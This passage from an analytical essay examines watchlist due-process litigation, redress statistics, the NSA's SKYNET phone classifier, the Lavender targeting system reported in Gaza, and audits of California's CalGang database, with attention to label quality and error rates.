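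Some of the *Latif* plaintiffs objected that the new procedure still let the government withhold too much. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the procedure satisfied due process in their cases, even though the government had not disclosed all of its reasons and evidence.

For people on the wider watchlist, *Elhady v. Kable* (2021) was a larger setback. A trial judge had ruled for a group of US citizens who complained of long detentions and searches at airports and borders. The appeals court in Virginia reversed, holding that such delays, and the damage to the plaintiffs' reputations, did not deprive them of a liberty that due process protects. The Constitution guarantees a fair procedure only to people who have lost something it protects. In the states that court covers, people who are delayed by the watchlist but can still fly therefore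 have little basis for demanding the kind of notice that people barred from flying won in *Latif*.

The government removed Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, from the No Fly List during his lawsuit and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same conduct.

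The ruling matters because a lawsuit prompts a review. According to GAO, when someone who has filed a redress inquiry also sues, the screening centre asks the agencies involved for any new information and gives them ten days to reply. Some people come off the list as a result. After *Fikre*, the government has to do more than remove the plaintiff from the list to close a case. Otherwise, removing plaintiffs could let it avoid the kind of questioning that uncovered Kelley's mistake.

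### Khalid and the evidence he could not see

Saad bin Khalid is a US citizen of Pakistani descent who grew up in both countries. In 2012, when he was 16 or 17, officials began searching and questioning him when he travelled to the United States. In 2019 he could not board a flight from Pakistan to the United States. He applied to DHS TRIP, learned that he was on the No Fly List, and asked why. He sued over the No Fly List and the wider watchlist. On 14 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against him in two opinions by the same three judges.

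Pillard's (2026) opinion in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, which her two colleagues joined, concerns the No Fly List. It quotes the unclassified summary that Khalid received in January 2022, which classed him as a threat who was "operationally capable" of a violent act of terrorism. Officials cited concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candour when the FBI interviewed him in 2012 on his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008, when he would have been 12 or 13.

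The quoted passages do not name the organisation or describe the association. Khalid's lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor at the interview and had answered truthfully as far as he could remember, that he had no links with foreign terrorists, and that he had neither the wish nor the ability to carry out an attack. Unlike the man who had been to Libya, who could explain particular journeys, Khalid could only deny a general charge. He suspected that the allegations came from his estranged mother and called her statements inherently unreliable. If he was right, he had relevant evidence about the source but could not confirm that she was the source.

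TSA ordered that Khalid stay on the list in June 2022. When he challenged the order, the government gave the judges its full administrative record but withheld parts of it from him and his lawyers. Some of the withheld material was classified, and the rest was law enforcement information or information that TSA considers too sensitive to release.

American courts rarely decide a case on evidence that one side cannot see. This court's earlier decisions allow it when the government properly claims a privilege, shows a compelling national security concern, and first discloses as much as it safely can. Pillard found that officials had explained in detail why they were withholding the law enforcement and TSA material. The officials did not specifically justify withholding the classified material, but the judges read it themselves and agreed that it should stay secret. The judges then relied on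 the whole record to uphold the order.

The judges' reading was a real check, because they do not work for the agencies that listed Khalid. They confirmed, for example, that TSA had acted on permissible factors and not on his being a young Muslim man with Pakistani roots. But they asked only whether TSA had "substantial evidence", not whether he is a terrorist. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as sufficient, and courts apply even that test with great deference in national security cases. TSA had closely followed the screening centre's analysis, and the court thought this reasonable because the centre knows more about the subject.

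So the centre judged the intelligence, TSA relied on the centre, and the court deferred to TSA. The reviews by a senior official and three judges are therefore not independent evidence that the label is correct, though an agency could truthfully tell an overseer that they had taken place. All four reviewers worked from information the listing agencies had assembled, and nobody outside those agencies had been able to challenge its source.

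Khalid's constitutional objections failed too. The court held that Americans have a right to travel but no fundamental right to travel by air, so Khalid could use other means. Khalid now lives in Pakistan, so he would have to fly to Canada or Mexico and cross the US border by land, according to *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (Papers, Please!, 2026). Papers, Please!, which campaigns for the right to travel, wants Congress to give listed people an explicit right to sue.

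### Two lists and two courts

Judge Karen Henderson wrote the other opinion, on the wider watchlist. She accepted that the watchlist was probably harming Khalid by causing searches at land borders and delaying his wife's visa. But she held that the trial court could not hear his claim.

The difficulty arises from how the government divides responsibility for the lists. The screening centre alone decides who is on the watchlist, and people normally challenge its decisions in a trial court. TSA issues the final order in the No Fly List redress procedure, and a federal statute allows only appeals courts to set aside TSA's orders. Everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so removing Khalid from the watchlist would also remove him from the No Fly List. A trial judge who ordered his removal would in effect set aside TSA's order, and Henderson concluded that the trial judge had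 no power to do that.

The appeals court could not take up the watchlist claim itself, because the statute covers TSA and not the screening centre. All three judges rejected the government's argument that the court could do so.

Henderson thought Khalid had to get off the No Fly List first, through the appeals court or a new redress inquiry, and could then challenge the watchlist entry before a trial judge. She described review of that entry as only temporarily unavailable.

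Judge Cornelia Pillard, who had written the No Fly List opinion, dissented from this one. She argued that an order to take Khalid off the watchlist would bind the screening centre, not TSA. It would leave TSA's order with nothing to apply to, but would not set it aside. The centre can already remove a person from the watchlist whenever it likes, and nobody thinks this usurps the appeals court's power. She saw no reason why a judge should not be able to order it to do so. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, "neither we nor the district court can review" the claim that the centre wrongly put Khalid on the watchlist.

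The judges also disagreed about what TSA had checked. Henderson reasoned that anyone who meets the stricter No Fly standard must also meet the watchlist standard, so TSA must have found that Khalid met both. Pillard replied that TSA's order did not mention the watchlist standard, and that TSA treats the watchlist entry as settled before its own review. Nothing in the record established that the centre routinely gives TSA everything it has on a person, and the centre might even hold information that undermines TSA's conclusions.

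Pillard's account of provenance is more persuasive than Henderson's. Henderson relied mainly on the wording of the two standards and a TSA official's sworn statement that Khalid met both. Pillard looked at which documents pass between the agencies. If an official accepts an entry as a premise, the official's decision cannot count as a second finding that the entry is correct. But Pillard could not say that the centre was withholding evidence in Khalid's favour. Papers, Please! goes further than the dissent by treating it as established that the centre relied on evidence TSA never saw.

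The ruling may have less effect than it first appears. The screening centre reviews its entries on US citizens and residents twice a year, and each review produces a new decision that replaces TSA's order. Pillard wrote that the June 2022 order had therefore long been out of date, and that Khalid could immediately bring one lawsuit against the centre over both lists, provided he did not use DHS TRIP again. Henderson agreed that he could challenge a later decision by the centre, but she would not consider such a challenge in this case because his complaint did not raise one.

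This gives a person a reason not to complete the redress procedure. The procedure is how he finds out why he is on the No Fly List, but completing it produces the TSA order that keeps his watchlist claim out of court until the centre's next review. Pillard's workaround also depends on the centre carrying out those reviews on schedule, which GAO asked it to start monitoring.

Khalid could also ask the Supreme Court to hear his case, but Papers, Please! thought the Court was unlikely to agree. He first sued in 2021, and as of April 2026 no court had ruled on whether the centre's evidence justified keeping him on the watchlist.

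### How often redress changes an entry

Few people get as far as Khalid did. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023, according to GAO. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist. Some people, for instance, had been picked at random for extra screening. Only 289 inquiries, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. They ended as follows:

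| Outcome | Inquiries | Share, as GAO rounds it |
|---|---|---|
| No change in watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Misidentified, and never on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive sub-list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 people who were never listed leaves 268 who were on the watchlist. Of these, 97 (36%) were removed or downgraded.

The 36% covers only people who chose to apply, so it is not an error rate for the whole list. The ACLU reported a different percentage as an error rate in 2009. People who know they have been wronged are probably more likely to complain than people with a reason to avoid attention, which would make the figure higher than the rate for the whole list. But people whose mistaken entries have never caused them visible trouble will not apply. The figures also cover only US persons, who are a very small part of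 the list.

A removal also does not prove that the original decision was wrong. Officials told GAO that an entry can be justified when an agency makes it but not later, for example because the person has cut ties with a suspect. The outcome figures do not separate these cases from those in which the information was false from the start. Auditors need that distinction to decide whether to recommend more frequent reviews, to catch outdated labels, or better evidence at the time of nomination, to avoid false ones.

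The 171 unchanged entries are no more conclusive, because a review that applies the reasonable suspicion standard to the existing file will uphold an entry based on a convincing lie. At most, the numbers show that the government changed more than a third of these 268 entries when somebody had a reason to look at them again. That is a good reason to review entries without waiting for a complaint.

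The fuller procedure that followed *Latif* has produced very few results to judge it by. In the same period, nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of September 2023, officials had downgraded one and were still considering the other eight. One person appealed to the head of TSA and stayed on the list. GAO found that the agencies had no overall time limits for redress and recommended that they set some.

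### Whether to tell people that they are listed

Most people who think they are on the watchlist are wrong. Of the 370 people who complained in 2022 that they were on it, nine were. Travellers whom officers repeatedly take aside cannot tell whether the cause is a watchlist entry, a namesake, an old conviction or chance.

Supporters of secrecy can cite this as evidence that it works, since a real suspect would be just as uncertain. Beth Williams, a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, dissented from the Board's majority, arguing that disclosure helps terrorists. If the government answered every inquiry truthfully, a group planning an attack could have each member inquire and then use those who were not listed. If officials refused to answer only people on the list, the refusal would reveal that they were listed, so officials prefer to give everyone the same reply.

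The Board's majority did not accept that this settled the matter. The danger depends on whom the government tells and what it tells them. Someone turned away at the gate already has strong grounds to think they are on the No Fly List, so confirming it tells them little. US citizens and residents in that position have been able to get confirmation since 2015. Officials would reveal more by telling someone on a milder sub-list, who may not have noticed anything unusual. They would reveal still more by disclosing the evidence, which might identify an informant.

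Alsup drew a similar line in *Ibrahim*. He accepted that warning people before the government acts against them would help terrorists, and he refused to require it. But he thought a court can consider what a person is owed once the government has done them concrete harm. When the full reasons must stay secret, he suggested two possible compromises, though he was not sure that either would always be safe. Officials could provide a general summary, as they have done since 2015, or agents could cover their concerns in an interview with the person without revealing the basis for them.

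An interview might have helped Khalid more than the summary did, because an agent who knew which organisation was at issue could have asked about particular people and dates. It would also have created new evidence, which a review of the existing file cannot do. But a person who does not know why a question is being asked may answer it badly, and one of the government's stated concerns was how candid Khalid had been in an FBI interview as a teenager.

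The Board can no longer press the majority's view. Williams was its only member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

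## Two systems trained on suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

The FBI's 2026 request for AI left open whether the bureau wants to score new people by how similar they are to people already on the watchlist. Other agencies have built systems that work this way. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran SKYNET, a programme that scored phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of known al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender, an Israeli military system, rated nearly every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, according to officers who used it. The NSA's slides document how its analysts tested SKYNET. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military rejects their account.

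### Finding couriers among 55 million phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of 20 leaked slides from an NSA presentation of June 2012, describes the experiment. The analysts started with a few phones that couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were thought to use, and looked for others used in similar ways. They worked from metadata, such as which towers a phone connected to, without listening to calls or tracing whom the couriers had called. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. That figure counts phone identifiers rather than people, and one person may carry two phones or a family may share one.

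The analysts described each phone by 80 features. One feature was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users. A second slide deck that The Intercept published lists other behaviour SKYNET looked for, including repeated visits to places of interest, phones that only received calls, frequent switching off, and frequent changes of SIM card or handset. Many people with no link to al-Qaeda behave like this. For example, a travelling salesman visits many towns, and someone short of money may receive calls but not make them.

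The positive examples were seven phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. The analysts described them as phones "that we were provided", so somebody else had decided that they belonged to couriers. The slides do not record who decided this or on what evidence. The analysts drew the negative examples at random from the rest of the population and assumed that none of these phones belonged to a target.

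Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every phone by its distance from that average. They then tried a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, such as whether it used more than 40 towers in a month. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random part of the data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

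To compare the methods, the analysts set a threshold at which each one missed half of the couriers, and measured how many of 100,000 random phones still scored above it. Multiplying those false positive rates by 55 million gives the last column:

| Positive examples | Method | Random phones above the threshold | Implied number among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven couriers' phones | Distance from the average | 20% | 11,000,000 |
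| Seven couriers' phones | Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Seven couriers' phones plus others from intelligence reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The random forest was a large improvement, but couriers are so rare that even at the lowest false positive rate, most of the phones it flagged would not belong to couriers. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a classifier that caught half of them would find 500. About 0.5% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers at a false positive rate of 0.18%, and about 10% at a rate of 0.008%.

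### Learning from positives and unlabelled people

The NSA had a few people labelled as couriers and a large population whose status nobody knew, but no confirmed non-couriers. Practitioners call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. Treating the unlabelled people as negatives mislabels few of them when the trait is rare. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about two of those, and two wrong labels would hardly affect training.

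Undiscovered couriers could matter more in testing. A rate of 0.008% in 100,000 phones is only eight phones, and if two of them belonged to undiscovered couriers, the analysts would have counted two successes as false alarms. The projection of 4,400 among the 55 million is also rough because a count as small as eight is statistically compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

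The scores also need careful reading. Suppose that the agency has identified a share *c* of all couriers, and that these are a random sample of couriers. Then, for a phone with any given set of features:

probability that the phone has a label = *c* × probability that it belongs to a courier

A classifier trained to separate labelled phones from unlabelled ones estimates the left-hand side. It can still rank phones correctly, because multiplying every probability by the same number does not change their order. But each score is only *c* times the true probability. If the agency knows a fifth of all couriers, a phone with a 50% chance of belonging to one will score 10%. To correct the score, the agency would have to know how many couriers exist, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

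Known couriers are unlikely to be a random sample of all couriers. An agency mostly discovers the careless ones, or those who worked for leaders it was already watching. A classifier trained on them ranks people by how closely they resemble couriers who got caught, so careful couriers may rank low.

### What a test on seven phones can show

Seven examples are few when each has 80 features. Suppose each feature occurs at random in half the population. Any six people would then have a 1 in 64 chance of all having a given feature, so on average they would share one or two of the 80 by coincidence. An algorithm cannot distinguish such coincidences from the habits of couriers.

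The analysts guarded against this in a standard way, by training on six couriers, scoring the seventh, and repeating until they had scored all seven. A coincidence among the six will not usually help to find the seventh. The press sometimes missed this precaution. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data. It quoted Patrick Ball, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, saying that if the NSA used the same records to train and to test, its assessment was "completely bullshit". The analysts did not do this with the couriers, but the slides leave unclear whether they did it with the 100,000 random phones. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so testing on the same phones would make the false positive rate look much too low.

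Even a properly conducted test on seven couriers gives only an imprecise estimate of how many couriers the classifier misses. To miss half of the seven, the threshold has to sit at about the middle courier's score, so the 0.18% is roughly the share of random phones that scored higher than that one courier's phone. If the seven were a random sample, the true share of all couriers above the threshold could easily be anywhere from 18% to 82%. Testing on a million random phones instead of 100,000 would not have narrowed that range.

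To find more positives, they searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier". They took the mobile numbers from the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data lowered the false positive rate from 0.18% to 0.008%.

But a phone number in a report about couriers might belong to a courier's cousin, his landlord or the informant who reported him. Selecting the numbers by their travel patterns also made the new examples resemble the old ones in the features the classifier used. Another of the analysts' measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It averages 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking. With seven couriers, one in second place and another in fifth would produce an average of at least 1/10 wherever the other five ranked, so a shift of a few places by one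 phone could explain the whole change.

### Ahmad Zaidan's score

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The slide lists his employer and his person number in TIDE, the classified database that feeds the US watchlist.

A reporter who covers militants has good reason to visit the places couriers visit and to see some of the same people. The classifier had little chance to learn the difference, because 100,000 random phones would include hardly any that belonged to such reporters. The false positive rate can therefore be very low across the whole population but high among journalists, aid workers or long-distance drivers. One case shows that a phone could rank at the top for "courier-like" travel when its owner had an obvious other reason to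 travel, but it isn't enough to estimate the rate in these groups.

Zaidan's TIDE entry makes the result harder to judge. An analyst could count his score as a success because officials already suspected him of some link with militants, even though neither that suspicion nor the score is evidence that he carried messages.

The analysts made a similar argument for the whole system. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were "tasked", meaning the NSA was already collecting their communications. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts wrote that this result led them to believe they were on the right track.

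The result is good evidence that the scores matched what interested the NSA, but weaker evidence that the classifier found couriers. The other 479 phones might have belonged to anyone. The count also rose from 5 to 21 when the analysts added phones from intelligence reports to the training data, and the NSA was probably already monitoring many of those phones. If the analysts left the same phones in the population they ranked, some of the phones the classifier ranked highly may have been its own training examples.

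### Whether the scores led to strikes

*The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Ars Technica, 2016) connected these error rates to American drone strikes in Pakistan. It quoted a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". That remark shows that metadata contributed to strikes, but not that anyone launched one because of a SKYNET score.

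Nothing published shows that SKYNET's results led to strikes. The slides call the results preliminary, present high-scoring phones as leads, and do not mention strikes. The second deck lists "Analytic Triage" as a stage after the automated analysis, which suggests that people decided which results to pursue. Nextgov thought SKYNET's purpose was unclear. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* noted that Martin Robbins of The Guardian had disputed the coverage by Ars Technica and The Intercept.

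The 99,000 is therefore not a count of people the NSA tried to kill, or even of people it suspected. An analyst with time to examine 500 phones would start at the top of the ranking and never reach most of the 99,000. If the NSA used the scores only to choose whom to monitor, a false positive meant that someone lost privacy and an analyst lost time. That is a real harm, but a programme with 10% precision might be useful for surveillance and would be indefensible as a basis for killing.

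### What Israeli officers described in public

Lavender was reportedly used for killing. Israeli officers described something like it before any journalist named the system. In 2023, Colonel Yoav, who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported him as saying that an AI system had identified commanders of Hamas missile units during the 2021 fighting.

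Human Rights Watch (2024) examined his presentation and concluded that the tool used positive-unlabelled learning "for finding new terrorists". The organization believed the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. It also cited a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine". Sariel's examples of suspicious features include being in a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

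Positive-unlabelled learning can rank people well if the labelled people are representative, so Human Rights Watch was too harsh on the mathematics when it called the method largely "unsubstantiated guesswork". Its argument that a high rank does not make someone a lawful target is stronger. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and an algorithm that flags people for changing phones reverses that presumption.

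### Who counted as a "Hamas operative"

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israel-based +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, the army decided that it could target any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. It had previously treated only senior commanders this way.

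A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so did not know who they were. If he was right, the labelled examples would have included too few of the junior operatives the army now wanted to find. A classifier trained mainly on commanders and specialists might learn habits that junior operatives do not share.

Another source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He argued that even someone who thought those employees deserved to die should worry about training on their communication patterns, because Lavender would learn to flag other people who communicated like civilians.

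For example, a rescue worker calls a dispatcher, colleagues, hospitals and the police, moves around at night, and goes to bombed buildings. Once the training data labels him positive, the algorithm looks for other people who do the same. Some will be rescue workers who have nothing to do with Hamas.

B. also said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people, but the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined an operative more broadly, he said, the system marked police officers and civil defence staff. Three other sources also gave a figure of about 37,000, roughly 1.6% of Gaza's population of 2.3 million.

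B. seems to have described two different changes. One was lowering the threshold, which means accepting weaker evidence that a person belongs to the same category. The other was broadening the definition of the category, so that marking a police officer counts as correct. An auditor could detect the lower threshold by checking a fresh sample against the old definition. But if the checkers also adopted the broader definition, their accuracy figure might not fall, even though more of the people marked were civilians.

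### What the 90% was measured against

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had marked 90% of them correctly, and the army then authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Until then, officers had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool.

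The sample was big enough for this purpose. If the staff checked 300 people, the true figure would be between about 87% and 93%, allowing for sampling error. SKYNET's analysts would have needed dozens of times as many couriers to reach that precision.

The standard the checkers applied matters more. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later writes that the other 10% were not members of the military wing at all. These standards differ because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. If the checkers tested for affiliation, they would have counted a clerk as a correct identification.

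The difference could be large. If a fifth of the 33,300 people who make up 90% of the 37,000 marked were affiliated with Hamas only through civilian jobs, they would add 6,660 people to the 3,700 acknowledged errors, and 28% of everyone marked would be outside the military wing. The fifth is an invented figure, and the true share could be near zero. One of Abraham's sources could not say where the boundary lay. He asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left.

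The checkers also needed evidence to compare with Lavender's output. They probably could not interview the people in the sample, so they presumably read intelligence files, which came from the same surveillance that Lavender had learned from. Reading the files would expose some mistakes, such as a man who shared a militant's name, but not errors in the files themselves. Those errors could make the measured accuracy too high or too low.

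The 90% figure applied to the threshold, definition and phone records used at one moment early in the war, and conditions then changed. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. In such cases, a correct label for the former owner can get the person now holding the phone killed. Another source said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war.

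According to the sources, the only remaining check on junior targets before the army assessed expected civilian deaths was confirming that the target was male, which B. said took about 20 seconds. This check can reveal that a suspect's phone has passed to his wife, but not that it has passed to his brother. Two sources said that the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, so one wrong label could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

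Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept a margin of error. A machine's judgements may be steadier than a grieving soldier's. The army could have tested this by having analysts assess the same sample without seeing Lavender's ratings, but nobody has reported such a comparison.

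The number of people killed because Lavender marked them is unknown. The 37,000 were potential targets, and the sources disagreed about how long the bombing of junior operatives lasted. One said it ended after the first week or two, while another said the lists expanded some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) promptly denied the central claims in an April 2024 statement to The Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

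In a fuller account published that June and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that connects information about operatives in terrorist organisations. Being in the database is not enough to make someone a target under the IDF's rules, which require an analyst to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to assess the expected civilian harm in that case before deciding whether to strike.

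The IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. On some points, though, one side must be wrong. The IDF says it assesses civilian harm strike by strike, while the officers described fixed numbers of permitted civilian deaths that applied to all junior targets.

The IDF's broad denial about predicting who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk. The IDF might answer that he was describing another tool, or one it no longer used in 2024. It has not published the information that would settle this, such as the database's fields, whether any of them is a score, and analysts' records of their independent checks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge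 the reported claims without access to the systems.

The IDF has also argued that its tools help civilians. In a statement to The Washington Post, also carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The quoted statement gives no error rate from before or after the IDF adopted the tools, though an analyst with better-organised files plausibly makes fewer mistakes.

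The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, opened in Venice. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reported that the film, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, four times as many as the 2024 article. The larger number makes it less likely that the accounts were invented, but the film is not fully independent confirmation, because the same journalist worked on both and some of the witnesses may be the same people. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported the IDF's reply that highly trained people, not AI, make targeting decisions, and said its senior officers were frustrated that the filmmakers had not shown them the film.

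Critics have since focused on the value of human approval. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argued that when officers approve targets in seconds, one can learn very little from their signatures about who is being killed or why. He cited the army's statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is nearly 430 a day, counting buildings as well as people. This pace makes hurried checks more likely, but estimating how long each one took would require knowing how many analysts shared the work.

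### Too few labels and too loose a category

SKYNET's main weakness was that it had only seven positives, too few to establish how many couriers the classifier finds, whatever its false positive rate. A reviewer could have found this by counting them. More confirmed couriers would have helped, but no amount of extra data of the same kind would fix Lavender's reported weakness. If the label covers civil defence workers, ten times as many labels would only make the classifier better at finding those workers.

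The two problems are also connected, because the easiest way to get more positives is to relax the definition. SKYNET's analysts did this when they moved from seven supposed couriers to phone numbers in reports that contained the word "courier". Their measured error rate fell by more than 95%, and they treated this as progress. The change would have satisfied an overseer who had asked only for a larger training set.

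A loose category can be reasonable for its original purpose. An analyst mapping how Hamas governed Gaza would want the Internal Security Ministry's employees in the data, and could label them all "Hamas" without harming anyone. The same label became dangerous if, as the sources said, officers began to read it as "member of the military wing" and to bomb houses because of it. This can happen without any change to the data, so to catch it an overseer would have to compare the definition the labellers used with the one the law requires for the current action. The IDF's own rules define the legal requirement as membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities.

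Neither system gave the people it scored a way to report a mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim at least knew that an airline had turned her away, so she could sue. The public learned of Zaidan's score only because somebody leaked the slides. A man in Gaza whom Lavender had wrongly marked could not tell an analyst that he had left Hamas years earlier, or that his phone used to belong to someone else.

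## Gang databases traced back to their source records

Outsiders have never seen the files behind Lavender's labels, but they have had better access to police gang databases, which list people officers believe to be gang members. A person can be listed without a conviction. The evidence is usually in ordinary documents, such as arrest reports and notes of jail interviews, so an auditor can ask for the document behind each label and count the labels that have none.

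### How weak signs add up to a label

California's police agencies share a database called CalGang, which listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. According to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), an agency could generally list someone as a gang member only if an officer affirmed that the person met at least two of ten criteria. The criteria included admitting membership, having gang tattoos, wearing gang clothes, associating with listed members and spending time in gang areas. Admitting membership during a jail interview about where to house a prisoner was enough on its own.

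An officer who sees a teenager chatting to a listed neighbour on a street that police regard as gang territory can tick two criteria, though the teenager may only live there. How much the second sign adds to the first depends on whether the two are independent. Suppose 1% of the young men in a district belong to gangs, and each sign is four times as common among members as among everyone else. One sign raises the chance that a man is a member from 1% to about 4%, and two independent signs raise it to about 14%. But if the men who show one sign nearly always show the other, because both come from living on that street, the chance stays near 4%, and the two-criteria rule treats both cases the same.

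The criterion about associates, which agencies used in 44% of first entries, also depends on somebody else's label. If the neighbour was listed by mistake, that listing still counts against the teenager, and once the teenager is in the database, his listing counts against his own friends. Agencies also decide which groups to label as gangs. The auditors examined nine gangs and asked whether each had met CalGang's definition when it was entered. The agencies could show this for only one, though later checks found that the other groups had since met the definition or that there was evidence nobody had filed.

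### What the CalGang auditors found

The auditors picked four agencies and took 25 listed people from each. Officers had entered 563 criteria for these 100 people, and the auditors looked for the document behind each one. A criterion passed if the document matched the CalGang entry. The auditors then judged whether the criteria that passed were enough to justify listing each person.

The agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of the 563 criteria (23%) and for 13 of the 100 people:

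| Criterion | Share of first entries that used it | Entries checked | Entries without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted membership | 58% | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Associates with listed gang members | 44% | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 104 | 16 (15%) |
| Frequents gang areas | 30% | 63 | 6 (10%) |
| Gang clothing | 25% | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Admitted membership in a jail interview | 24% | 35 | 3 (9%) |
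| Arrest for an offence typical of gangs | 11% | 70 | 29 (41%) |
| Gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 1 | 0 |

Nearly a quarter of the recorded admissions had no support, though admissions sound like the best evidence on this list. In some cases the document contradicted the supposed admission. One man told staff at the Sonoma county jail that he was not currently a member of the gang in question and asked not to be housed with it, and CalGang recorded this as an admission. The only criterion with any support in his case was that he associated with gang members, because an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a listed member had left.

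The failure rates for tattoos and gang areas are low partly because the auditors were lenient. They accepted a tattoo if an officer had written that it was gang-related. For gang areas, they accepted the database administrator's judgement even when the officer had written nothing. They were stricter about arrests. In nine of the failed cases they could find no arrest, and in the other 20 the offence was a common one, such as drug possession or a probation violation. CalGang had no list of typical gang offences, so the auditors used the one in the state's penal code. Sonoma's administrator objected that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", but the arrest was supposed to help establish that the person was a gang member. One Los Angeles entry cited a reliable informant whom no document mentioned. The administrator there explained that the reliable source was the officer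 who made the decision.

Fewer people failed the audit than criteria did, because most people had more criteria than they needed. Los Angeles and Sonoma each had 48 unsupported criteria, but Los Angeles had entered an average of 8.5 per person and Sonoma 4.8. Two of the 25 people from Los Angeles lacked adequate support, compared with seven of the 25 from Sonoma. But extra criteria are not necessarily extra proof of gang membership, because officers usually add them when they meet someone again. A person whom police stop often therefore has a label that is more likely to survive an audit, whether or not he is in a gang.

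The 13% is not an error rate for CalGang as a whole, because the auditors did not describe the 100 people as a random sample and took the same number from each agency regardless of its size. It also doesn't show that 13 people were not gang members, since some agencies replied that their files contained other observations they could have entered instead.

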